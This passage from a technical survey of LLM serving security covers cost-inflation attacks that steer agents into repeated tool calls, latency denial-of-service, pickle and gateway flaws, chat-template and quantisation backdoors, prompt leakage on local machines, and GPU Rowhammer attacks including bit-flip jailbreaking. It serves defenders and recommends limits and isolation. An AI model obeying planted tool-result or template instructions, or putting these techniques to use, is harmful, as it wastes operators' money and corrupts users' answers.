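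*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which the attacker controls the results of a tool that an agent already uses. The attacker pads the results and encourages the agent to keep calling the tool. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. However, the ordinary sessions involved a different task, and the costs leave out the discount for cached input, which would reduce the cost of repetitive sessions like these the most.

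A more controlled test showed a much smaller effect. On the same tasks, keeping full tool results in the history cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. The largest losses occurred in sessions with many turns, so limiting the number of calls probably helps more than shortening each result.

Agents also overspend when nobody is attacking them. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from public bug reports for 21 agent frameworks. A loop that retries a failed call may spend only a few cents each time, but it can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Spending limits are therefore useful even to a company that nobody wants to attack.

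### Whether long outputs delay other users

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker's long output slows down other customers. AutoDoS, one of the attacks in Gu and colleagues' survey, reportedly increased a service's response time by more than 250 times. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern serving engines largely prevent such delays from spreading to other customers.

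They ran Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on vLLM and a single Nvidia L40S chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. The server had up to 16 requests in progress at once. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests came from an attacker trying to prolong the output, other users' answers took about eight seconds instead of seven, and the time to first token hardly changed. (The paper also gives the increase as 3% to 5.7%, which doesn't match those times, but it is small either way.)

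Continuous batching explains the result, because a long request takes up only one place in the batch.

Memory is harder to share, because a long request keeps its growing KV cache until it finishes. When memory runs out, vLLM can't admit the next request in the queue, and any shorter requests behind it have to wait too. The engine also loses time when it has to discard and recompute a request's cache.

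Wang and colleagues therefore tested an attack designed to keep the cache memory full. They compared it with three attacks that lengthen outputs: Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack. The table gives the average time to first token for ordinary users. The last column shows a range because they tested two versions of the memory attack.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Memory attack |
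|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.12 s | 1.80 s | 0.85 s | 11–36 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 3.46 s | 10.55 s | 98–105 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 1.07 s | 13.29 s | 5–16 s |

These results only partly support the claim that long outputs don't harm other users. Engorgio never forced the engine to discard a cache, and it hardly affected anyone's wait. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack did force the engine to discard caches, and ordinary users often waited several seconds. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack did more harm than one version of the memory attack. Long outputs seem mostly harmless to other users while the cache has room, and the disagreement may partly come from tests on servers with different amounts of spare memory.

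Even before the memory runs out, these attacks can slow responses for other users. During an Engorgio attack, other users of Qwen3-8B received a new token every 48 milliseconds instead of every 35, because the chip had more cached data to read at each step.

The delays fell sharply when the researchers went from two chips to four, and eight chips largely defeated the attack. But the delays returned when more than about 80 ordinary users were active, because their requests used up the spare memory. A company with one busy server is therefore more exposed than the eight-chip results suggest, while a large provider may spread an attacker's requests over many machines.

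A scheduler that gives every user an equal share also helps, but an attacker can get around it by splitting the work into many short requests or using several accounts. On a company's own server, where employees can't easily create accounts, limiting how much cache memory each person's requests can hold at once would address the problem more directly.

### Who pays

| Setting | Who bears the cost |
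|---|---|
| Public API | The customer, for every token; on a free or flat-rate plan, the provider |
| Application with retrieval and tools | The developer, if users pay a fixed fee or nothing |
| Relay | The customer, if the relay charges by usage; otherwise the relay |
| Self-hosted server | The organisation, in electricity and chip time, and its other users, who wait |
| Device or robot | The owner, through a flat battery or a machine that reacts too late |
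| Inference split among several parties | Every party, because each runs its layers again for every extra token |

A customer who sends hostile prompts to a metered API pays for much of the resulting compute, which discourages the attack. In OverThink, the attacker instead writes a page that an application reads, and the application's developer pays for the compute.

A self-hosting company can also lose money even when all its users behave normally. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to write the same text with more, shorter tokens. On ordinary questions, the models used about 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as necessary, with little change in the quality of their answers. If a supplier delivered such a model, the company would pay for the extra work on every request. It could check for this by converting a sample of answers back into tokens and comparing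 the count with the number the model generated.

On devices, NMTSloth's inputs used more than 30 times as much of a mobile device's battery as normal ones. For a robot or car, the total delay matters more than how much one stage slows down. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

SlowTrack, an attack on the camera software of self-driving cars, made the object-tracking stage 454 times slower on average but the whole process only 28 times slower. Those numbers fit tracking normally taking about 6% of the total time. Slowing tracking tenfold would make the whole process only about 1.5 times slower, so a system allowed twice its usual time would still meet its deadline. With SlowTrack's much larger delays, simulated cars crashed about 95% of the time. A car that stops safely when its software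 is late would lose time instead of crashing.

### A daily budget for the help desk

A company can calculate the most that an attacker could cost it in a day:

largest daily bill = calls per day × (largest input × input price + largest output × output price) / 1,000,000

Suppose the help desk uses a model that accepts up to 200,000 input tokens and can generate up to 64,000, at the same prices as before and with no cache discount. The company's account allows 60 calls a minute, or 86,400 a day, and 300 employees use the assistant.

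| Limits in place | Largest charge per call | Calls per day | Largest daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those of the model and account | $0.52 | 86,400 | $44,928 |
| 20,000 input and 4,000 output tokens per call | $0.04 | 86,400 | $3,456 |
| The same, with 50 calls per employee | $0.04 | 15,000 | $600 |
| The same, with a total of $100 a day | $0.04 | 2,500 | $100 |

The VPN question from the first section cost $0.007, so ten such calls by every employee would cost $21 a day. A limit of $100 leaves room for busy days. (If the provider charges extra for writing to the cache, the calculation should use that higher input price.)

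The limit per employee keeps one hostile or careless person from spending more than $2. But a planted page that comes up in everyone's searches can still use up everyone's allowance, so the company also needs the overall limit. It should set a limit with the provider as well, because someone who steals the API key can bypass the help desk's software. All these limits depend on accurate token counts, which a later section discusses.

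A spending cap limits the financial loss from an attack, but it can also cause an outage. If a help desk has a daily cap of $100 and an attack uses it up by ten in the morning, nobody can use the help desk for the rest of the day. An alert at $50 would give staff some time to find the cause.

Software has to check the budget before each call. Khan found that existing tools often compare spending with the limit only after the provider has charged for the call. A safer method is to reserve the largest possible charge before the call and release the unused part afterwards.

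Agents working in parallel need to take turns reserving money, or several may spend the same remaining dollar. In Khan's test, uncoordinated agents exceeded a shared budget in all 30 trials, while properly coordinated ones never did. Khan also assumes that hidden reasoning may not count towards an output cap. OpenAI does count it, but developers should check this for each provider.

### Where to put the limits

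An output cap limits decoding effectively because the engine can stop after any token, but it does not limit prefill. A request for a one-word answer about a 200,000-token document still makes the engine process the whole document. In an agent, a cap on the final answer also does not limit the tool results that the engine has to process again on each call. The application should therefore check the size of a tool result before adding it to the context.

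Tests on self-driving software directly support limiting what enters a compute-heavy stage. The SlowTrack attack still worked when the detector passed on no more than 500 objects per frame, because false objects accumulated in the tracker across frames. The TrackShield defence limits how many objects enter the tracker's matching step. This limit alone cut the tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. With a different tracker, however, a step that ran before the limit was applied still took almost 11 seconds. Limits are therefore needed on every compute-heavy stage and on the request as a whole.

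Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the size of an agent's prompt, the prompt's growth between calls, the number of repeated calls and the total cost. The application checks all four limits before it returns a tool result to the model. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed, but none of the attackers had adapted to them. Asking the model to be brief is a much weaker defence, since the model may not comply.

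Such safeguards seem to be rare. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools, and found that only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit and only one limited cost. These figures may overstate the problem, because the limits belong mainly in the application that calls the tools.

Limits also interfere with legitimate work. An output cap is most likely to cut off answers to the hardest questions, and a company can't know in advance how much reasoning a legitimate question will need. Deleting old tool results saves money, but an agent may need them later. On tasks that depended on earlier results, Zhang and colleagues' agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases after deletion, compared with 10 or 11 when the software kept short summaries. Summaries are the better choice for most agents, even though they save slightly less.

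Limits on total use can turn away many honest users. Gu and colleagues describe a system in which devices send difficult images to a shared cloud model, and an attacker floods it with requests from many false identities. Limiting total requests from users who hadn't logged in cut the delay for the slowest 1% of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the rejection rate for honest requests from those users from 2.8% to 52.1%. The system protected capacity for users who had logged in, so a help desk that requires a login could keep serving its employees while restricting everyone else.

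## Flaws in serving software, model files and exposed servers

The attacks described so far leave the operator in control of the server. An attacker who can run code on the server can read the weights, prompts and answers from its memory, and so does not need to time cache hits or trick the model into revealing a prompt. The server usually also holds credentials for databases, tools and cloud accounts, and the attacker can use its chips to make money.

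Gateways attract attackers for similar reasons. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers. It can hold a company's key for every provider and, like any relay, it has access to every prompt and answer. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments.

### Old weaknesses in new software

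Most of the flaws in this software are of kinds that programmers have known about for decades.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | A program rebuilds data from received bytes in a format that can also carry code, and runs the code | vLLM, SGLang, LMCache |
| Missing authentication | A service carries out requests without checking who sent them | LMCache |
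| Server-side request forgery | An outsider makes the server send a request to an address that only the server can reach | LMCache, LMDeploy |
| Memory error | A program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for its data | llama.cpp |
| Default key | The software comes with a publicly known key, and the operator never changes it | LiteLLM |

Request forgery is especially harmful in a cloud, where a server can often fetch its own account credentials from an internal address.

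Many of these flaws are in the connections between machines. A large model may run on several servers that constantly exchange data, and developers tend to assume that nobody else can reach those connections. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November example in llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on laptops and small servers. An optional component spreads the work over several machines, and a memory error there let anyone who could reach the component crash the server or run code on it. The flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but it didn't affect people who ran llama.cpp without that component.

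### ShadowMQ: one mistake copied between engines

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for running Meta's models, received internal messages in Python's pickle format. Pickle data can contain code that runs when a program unpacks it. The messages arrived over ZeroMQ, a common messaging library, and Llama Stack didn't check who had sent them, so anyone who could open a connection could run code on the server.

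Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces this to developers copying whole files from one another's projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo published the full account in November 2025, and The Hacker News covered it in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025).

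Meta and Modular fixed the flaw by switching to formats that carry only data, so a hostile message can no longer contain executable code. Nvidia kept the old format but added an authentication code, computed with a secret key, that the receiver checks before accepting a message. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but one who has taken over a server and its key could still attack the others.

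vLLM's position is less clear. Oligo counts its flaw as fixed because a newer engine without the flaw had become the default. The maintainers' own advisory, which Corgea's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* reproduces, says they decided not to repair the old engine and advised anyone still using it across several machines to secure the network. That was a reasonable use of the maintainers' time, but an operator who had switched the old engine back on stayed vulnerable after updating.

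Oligo also reported that SGLang's fixes were incomplete and that Microsoft had not patched Sarathi-Serve, a research engine. The same mistake appeared in vLLM's optional link to a system called Mooncake. That flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), and was fixed in vLLM 0.8.5. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes the same mistake in versions of LMDeploy, another serving engine, before 0.16.0. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after unpacking it, by which time any code inside had already run.

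### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

LMCache stores KV caches outside the serving engine so that several vLLM servers can share them. On 7 October, almost a year after Oligo's report, the security company JFrog disclosed that LMCache's multi-process mode had the same kind of flaw. An attacker could run code on the cache server by sending a single message, without logging in.

By default, only programs on the same machine could connect to LMCache. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for managing many servers, accepted connections from every network the machine was on. An operator who followed that example would have been more exposed than one who kept the default. The official software images also ran the program with full administrator rights.

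No fix existed on the day of disclosure. Version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw by 16 October, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The new version replaces pickle with a safe format, limits the example to the local machine and no longer runs with full rights.

Updating may not be enough, because other researchers reported more flaws in the same week. vuln.today, a listing of software flaws, describes four in LMCache versions up to 0.5.5 and marks none as patched. Two management services accepted commands from anyone who could reach them, and one also revealed the server's credentials. A third service ran any script it received, and a fourth allowed request forgery. The Hacker News reports that the test versions of 0.5.6 made one management service accept only local connections by default, which helps but doesn't add a login. Until LMCache's developers confirm fixes for all four flaws, operators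 should keep every LMCache service off any network that ordinary users or other tenants can reach.

### LiteLLM: default keys, exploited flaws and a poisoned release

Wiz's researchers used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code for weaknesses. They found that outsiders without a valid key could open a session with the part of LiteLLM that connects models to tools. The harm depended on which tools were connected. For example, an attacker who reached a database tool could run queries. A second flaw let an administrator run code on the host with full rights.

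The second flaw matters because administrator access was easy to get on some servers. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that 9.6% of them, about 295, accepted the default master key or required no login, so anyone could exploit the flaw on those servers.

LiteLLM has patched both flaws, but attackers were already using the first. Wiz recorded attacks on its decoy servers (honeypots), and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Wiz also showed that a feature for forwarding requests can expose cloud credentials. LiteLLM doesn't consider this a vulnerability and hasn't changed the feature, so protection depends on keeping attackers out of the administrator's account.

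*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two more flaws in October. According to *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (Torres, 2026), on 26 November the security company VulnCheck added a flaw that lets attackers run operating-system commands to its list of exploited flaws. That listing relies on public reports of attacks, and CISA's catalogue does not include the flaw.

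In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker used the key to steal three access tokens for the company's code repositories and, on 21 October, published a version of LiteLLM that collected users' credentials.

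The poisoned version stayed on the main Python package index for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but there were probably fewer victims, because automated systems often download a package many times. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

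### Open servers and what intruders do with them

Many intruders don't need a software flaw, because the operator has left the server open. In January 2026 the research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys reported that 293 days of scanning had found about 175,000 public addresses running Ollama, in 130 countries. The total may count some machines more than once, because home internet addresses change. The number open at any one time was much lower, and a stable core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Oligo separately found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. An open connection isn't necessarily exploitable, but a company has little reason to leave one exposed to the internet.

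The simplest use of a stolen server or key is to run models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Some intruders sell that access. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) describes 35,000 attack sessions on the company's decoys and links them to a marketplace that resold access to models at a discount. A customer who chooses an unusually cheap relay could therefore be using a hijacked server, in addition to facing any risk from pooled credentials.

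Other intruders use the chips to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo gives the example of ShadowRay, a campaign against servers running Ray. Mining is fairly easy to notice because it keeps the chips busy. But a server may keep working normally after its credentials are stolen, and the stolen keys remain useful after the operator has cleaned the server.

### Model files that carry code

Pickle was also the usual format for model weights for years, so opening a downloaded model could run code hidden in the file. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that a scan of more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, found 91 malicious ones. That is about one in 7,700, which is a lower bound because the scan could only find code that its detector recognised.

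Scanning has since become routine. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These numbers are not comparable with the 91, because they include suspicious issues, which are often harmless.

Scanners also miss many attacks. Many look for a list of dangerous functions, but Python code can reach those functions in a huge number of ways. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which common AI software loads pickled models, and existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe. PickleBall, a 2025 design, allows only the functions that a particular kind of model needs. In tests it blocked every malicious model but refused about a fifth of the harmless ones.

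A format such as safetensors is safer because it stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Restricting what a pickle may do also helps, but the restriction is software and can fail. In 2025 the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, repaired a supposedly safe loading mode that still allowed attackers to run code. Some models also come with separate Python programs, and operators should read these before allowing them to run.

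### Altered templates and models that change when compressed

A model file can make a model behave badly even if it contains no harmful code. Many model files include a chat template, a short program that arranges the system prompt and messages into one sequence before the model processes them. An altered template can insert hidden instructions into some conversations and leave the rest unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026) tested this on 18 models. When the hidden instructions were active, the accuracy of factual answers fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change at other times. Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the files.

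Such an attack leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the original weights wouldn't reveal it. The operator can get the template from the original developer and compare it as text with their own copy, which takes a few minutes.

Compression offers another hiding place. Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that they take less memory. In a simple version with step size s, a weight w becomes

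Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

With s = 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 round to 0.3. Two models with different weights can therefore become identical after quantisation, so a model that behaves well at full precision can behave badly once quantised. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated this with a family of formats used by llama.cpp. In one test, models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often after quantisation.

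A company that downloads a full-precision model and compresses it for its laptops should test the exact compressed file it plans to serve, not only the original. Ordinary tests may still miss behaviour that appears only for unusual requests, so the source of the file also matters.

### Patching quickly and closing the network

Patching quickly matters more now that AI can work out which flaw a software update repairs. LiteLLM (2026) assumes that attacks used to follow public warnings but now follow the release of a fix. In April 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an attempt to exploit a request-forgery flaw in LMDeploy less than 13 hours after the flaw became public, whereas a company that updates its servers once a month could take weeks to install a fix.

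LiteLLM responded by giving some fixes to paying customers first. On 6 October it finished repairing a flaw that let outsiders become administrators on servers with an enterprise licence. It distributed the fix privately, then published it on 27 October. Reaching every affected customer was harder than building the private channel, and delayed publication by a week. Private distribution worked because the flaw affected only paying customers. If a flaw affected everyone, the same method would leave users of the free version exposed for longer, and LiteLLM is still considering how to include them.

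Updating promptly can also protect against flaws that have not yet been announced. On 6 December, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026) listed a critical flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that lets outsiders read files without logging in. LiteLLM had released the first safe versions on 27 October, so operators who updated then already had the fix.

Yet a company that installed every release immediately would also have installed the poisoned one. A sensible compromise is to install announced security fixes within hours and let ordinary releases wait a few days. The company should also specify the exact version of each package, so that a rebuild doesn't fetch a newer one.

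Network isolation can help when no patch exists yet, as in the first days of the LMCache flaw. The company with the help desk should let employees reach only the gateway, require a login there, and keep the engine, cache and management services on a private network. It should also limit which addresses the server can contact, which makes request forgery and data theft harder.

Isolation doesn't prevent every attack. JFrog warned that a firewall doesn't protect LMCache from machines that are still allowed to connect. Even a service that accepts only local connections may be reachable through a browser on the same machine. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious web page run code through a developer's local copy of Ray. Researchers disclosed the flaw in November 2025. In August 2026, CISA reported active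 attacks and gave US federal agencies three days to install the fix.

### Testing engines with many requests at once

Developers can find some flaws before attackers do by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary fuzzers, which send one odd input at a time, miss bugs that occur only when valid requests overlap. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, varies a schedule of requests, including when each one starts and whether the user cancels it. It monitors response times and cache use, and keeps the schedules that put the serving engine under unusual strain.

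A wrong answer is harder to detect than a crash, because a model can give different answers for harmless reasons. When an answer looks suspicious, GRIEF repeats the request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It then calculates

Δ = L(new token) − L(original token)

where L is the log-probability of each token in the repeated run. If the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.40, Δ is only about 0.02, and rounding could explain the change. If they are 0.98 and 0.001, Δ is about 6.9, and something in the engine has probably gone wrong. GRIEF dismisses a difference only if Δ is below a set limit and the original token is still among the likeliest.

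The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type adds up to 13. The engines' developers confirmed 10.

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts the answer to another | 7 | 7 |
| One request holds up the others | 4 | 2 |
| The engine crashes or stops responding | 2 | 1 |

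The corrupted answers are the most worrying because they were fluent and the server reported no error. In tests on mathematics problems, an attacking request from one user could change the final answer another user received, while an ordinary request running at the same time did not. Changing the text of the attacking request did not change the corrupted answer, so the attacker could spoil an answer but not control its content.

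One delay was also much worse than those caused by long outputs alone. A single client with one request in progress at a time held up eight other clients for 47 minutes. Only 16 of their requests produced a first token in that time, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds instead of 12 milliseconds. The server had a fast chip, a very small model and plenty of spare capacity, so more hardware might not have helped. Service returned to normal when the attack stopped.

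GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes. The server crashed some time after the requests that caused it, and its log showed mostly successful answers just beforehand. An operator would have had trouble finding the cause from that log, but GRIEF had saved the full schedule and could replay it for the developers.

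## Attacks on devices, accelerators and confidential computing

An attacker who shares the machine running a model, or has physical access to it, may not need a flaw in the serving software. Chips compute on unencrypted data, so while the model runs, its weights, the prompt and the intermediate values are in memory in readable form. Another program on the machine may be able to read or change them. An attacker with physical access can also copy the disk or attach equipment to the circuit board.

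### Prompts that stay behind on a local machine

Many people run a model on their own computer to keep their prompts private. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested how well this works. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama built LLAnalyzer, a set of tools that puts a random identifier in each prompt and then looks for it where it should no longer be. They applied it to llama.cpp and two desktop programs, LM Studio and Ollama, at four boundaries.

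| Boundary | What should hold | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A malformed model file does no harm | Supplier of a model file | llama.cpp rejected every malformed file |
| Lifetime | The prompt leaves memory after the answer | Another program under the same user account | llama.cpp failed, leaving 13 or 14 readable copies per request |
| Persistence | The prompt does not end up on disk unintentionally | Another program under the same user account | LM Studio failed with its default settings; Ollama passed |
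| Isolation | One client cannot reach another's conversation | Another client with a valid key | llama.cpp's server failed in 200 of 200 trials |

In the integrity test, 24 hours of fuzzing the file loader, with more than 12 million runs, produced no crashes. That is encouraging, but Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a memory error in the same loader that became public in 2026. A file with an altered chat template would also pass this test because it is well formed.

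Prompts stay in memory after they are needed because the server copies them when it reads the request, applies the chat template or enlarges a text buffer, and doesn't overwrite the old copies when it releases the memory. After 12 users had used one server in turn, the prompts of 11 were still recoverable. A patch that wiped some of these copies cut the recoverable text from 10.8 to 3.4 megabytes, but the prompts of 11 users could still be recovered. Wiping the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, so the difficulty is finding every copy rather than the time needed to erase them. Running part of the model on a GPU didn't help, because the CPU still handles the text. Once the server process had ended, the researchers found no copies in the memory they examined.

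This matters less on a personal laptop, where malicious software running under the user's own account can often record what the user types anyway. Some systems, including Ubuntu by default, also restrict one program from reading another's memory. It matters more on a shared server, where an intruder who breaks in today could read last week's conversations. Restarting the server regularly is a crude but easy precaution.

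LM Studio wrote prompts to an unencrypted log, where they remained for days. Turning off its setting for logging sensitive data stopped this. A company that deploys LM Studio should turn that setting off and delete the existing logs.

The isolation failure involves an optional llama.cpp feature that saves conversations on the server. The server checks that a client has a valid key, but not that the saved conversation belongs to that client. After a second client loaded someone else's conversation, the model repeated a planted secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, and Phi-4 only once in 50 trials. Phi-4's low rate does not protect users, since the attacker already has the saved conversation and can keep asking. The researchers reported the flaw to the maintainers. An operator can avoid it by leaving the feature off or by running a separate server process for each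 department.

### Models taken from apps and devices

A company that ships a model inside an app gives a copy to everyone who installs it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,468 Android apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all. The study still extracted models from 66% of the apps that used encryption or some other protection, by examining the apps while they ran.

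Those apps contained much smaller models than today's assistants, and the percentages are out of date. But encrypting a model file still has the same limitation in 2026, because the app has to decrypt the weights before using them, and whoever controls the phone can read its memory at that moment.

Phones also have a hardware-protected area that the owner can't easily read, but it is usually too small for a language model. A model with eight billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up four gigabytes, so some designers put only a few layers in the protected area. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), Zhang, Gong and colleagues showed why this often fails. Most private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an attacker can combine the exposed layers with the public model and train a good substitute for the hidden part. They proposed leaving an unmodified public model outside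 and training the private part as small, separate pieces that fit in the protected area.

The help-desk company could apply the same idea to its laptops. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model, the base model is already public, and only the changes are worth protecting. It could keep those changes on a server, or leave confidential tickets out of the fine-tuning data so that little is lost if someone copies the changes. Disk encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it won't stop a logged-in employee from copying the model.

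### Leftover memory, caches and electromagnetic signals

GPU programs keep the data they are using in a small, fast area called local memory. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this area between programs. An attacker who could run a GPU program on the same machine could read what the previous program had left there. On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked during each query to a seven-billion-parameter model, which was enough to reconstruct the answer. Nvidia's cards did not show the flaw.

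The manufacturers responded with new drivers, firmware and chips that clear the memory, but not every older device received a fix. In 2026 the flaw is mainly a reason to update or retire old hardware.

An attacker who can't read another program's memory may still learn which parts of it the program uses. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table, which brings that token's row into the processor's cache. In *I Know What You Said* (2025), Gao, Hu and colleagues used an unprivileged program on the same computer to infer tokens from these cache accesses. Their reconstructed answers differed from the originals by an average edit distance of 5.2%, and their reconstructed prompts by 17.3%. The attacker needs to run native code on the same computer as the model, so users who only send requests to a server can't do this. The operator can prevent the attack by not running untrusted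 programs on that machine, or by keeping them from sharing the memory that holds the model file.

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions also depend on the numbers it processes. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath and colleagues, 2025) used emissions from Nvidia's small Jetson boards, which are common in robots and cameras, to recover the weights of image-recognition networks. The attacker needed to have the board in a laboratory and take a great many measurements. A language model has far more weights, so a thief who has the device can usually copy them more easily from storage or memory. The attack is a greater concern for devices that hold a small, valuable model that is always encrypted outside the chip.

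### Why one flipped bit can ruin a network

Memory cells store data as electrical charge. If a program repeatedly and rapidly accesses one row of cells, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers had studied it for years in ordinary computer memory before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000.

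They found only eight flips, but two of them were enough to ruin image classifiers. The networks stored each weight in 16 bits, in a format called FP16:

weight = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Here s is the sign, e is a five-bit exponent and m is a ten-bit fraction. The top bit of the exponent adds 16 to e, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. Each unit adds up many weighted inputs, so this one term dominates the sum, and later layers pass the error on. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all of those in a typical network.

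One such flip cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 network from 80.26% to 0.02%, which is worse than guessing at random among the test's 1,000 labels. Flips in the fraction hardly mattered, lowering average accuracy across five networks from 71.26% to 71.24% at worst.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressed models are more vulnerable because one flip can halve a four-bit weight or reverse its sign. But it compares this with a flip in the fraction of a 32-bit weight, which is the least harmful kind. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a flip can't multiply it by 65,536. However, many compressed formats store an FP16 scale for each block of weights, and a flip in the scale's exponent would corrupt the whole block.

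An operator will probably notice if bit flips make a model produce nonsense, but flips that change specific behaviour are harder to detect. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports jailbreaking language models by flipping at most 25 chosen bits, though an attacker would need those bits to be stored in vulnerable memory cells. The operator can check for both kinds of damage by regularly comparing a checksum of the weights in memory with that of the original file.

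### From wrong answers to control of the machine

The Hacker News (2026) reports that three more attacks from April 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, could use bit flips to take control of the host computer, so the threat is not limited to the model. The attacks change the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. An ordinary program can then read and write all of that memory and go on to attack the rest of the machine.

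Nvidia's main advice had been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. If three or more flip, it may change the wrong bit and report no error. GPUHammer measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning tasks with ECC on, and ECC also takes up about 6% of the memory. These drawbacks seemed acceptable because ECC stopped all the attacks known at the time.

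It no longer stops them all. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. If flips fall at random with probability p per bit, the expected number of 128-bit blocks with two flips is about

N × 8,128 × p²

where N is the number of blocks and 8,128 is the number of pairs among 128 bits. Five hundred times as many flips therefore produce 250,000 times as many double flips. On the RTX A5000, the team found about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte. The formula predicts roughly 260 double flips, and the team found 306.

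With ECC on, the RTX A6000 crashed about once an hour under attack, and a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes to recover from each crash. The team also gained full administrator rights on the host with ECC on, after four days of preparation and less than two minutes of attack. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says this worked on all four cards, but the GPUThor paper reports testing it only on the A6000. The other three were rented from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on, so they couldn't follow Nvidia's earlier recommendation to use it.

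The results depend heavily on the card and its memory:

| Memory | Flips found | No flips found | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000; RTX 3060 | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 laptop version, newer Ada workstation cards | Optional on many cards; GPUThor defeats it on the A6000 |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 | Depends on the card |
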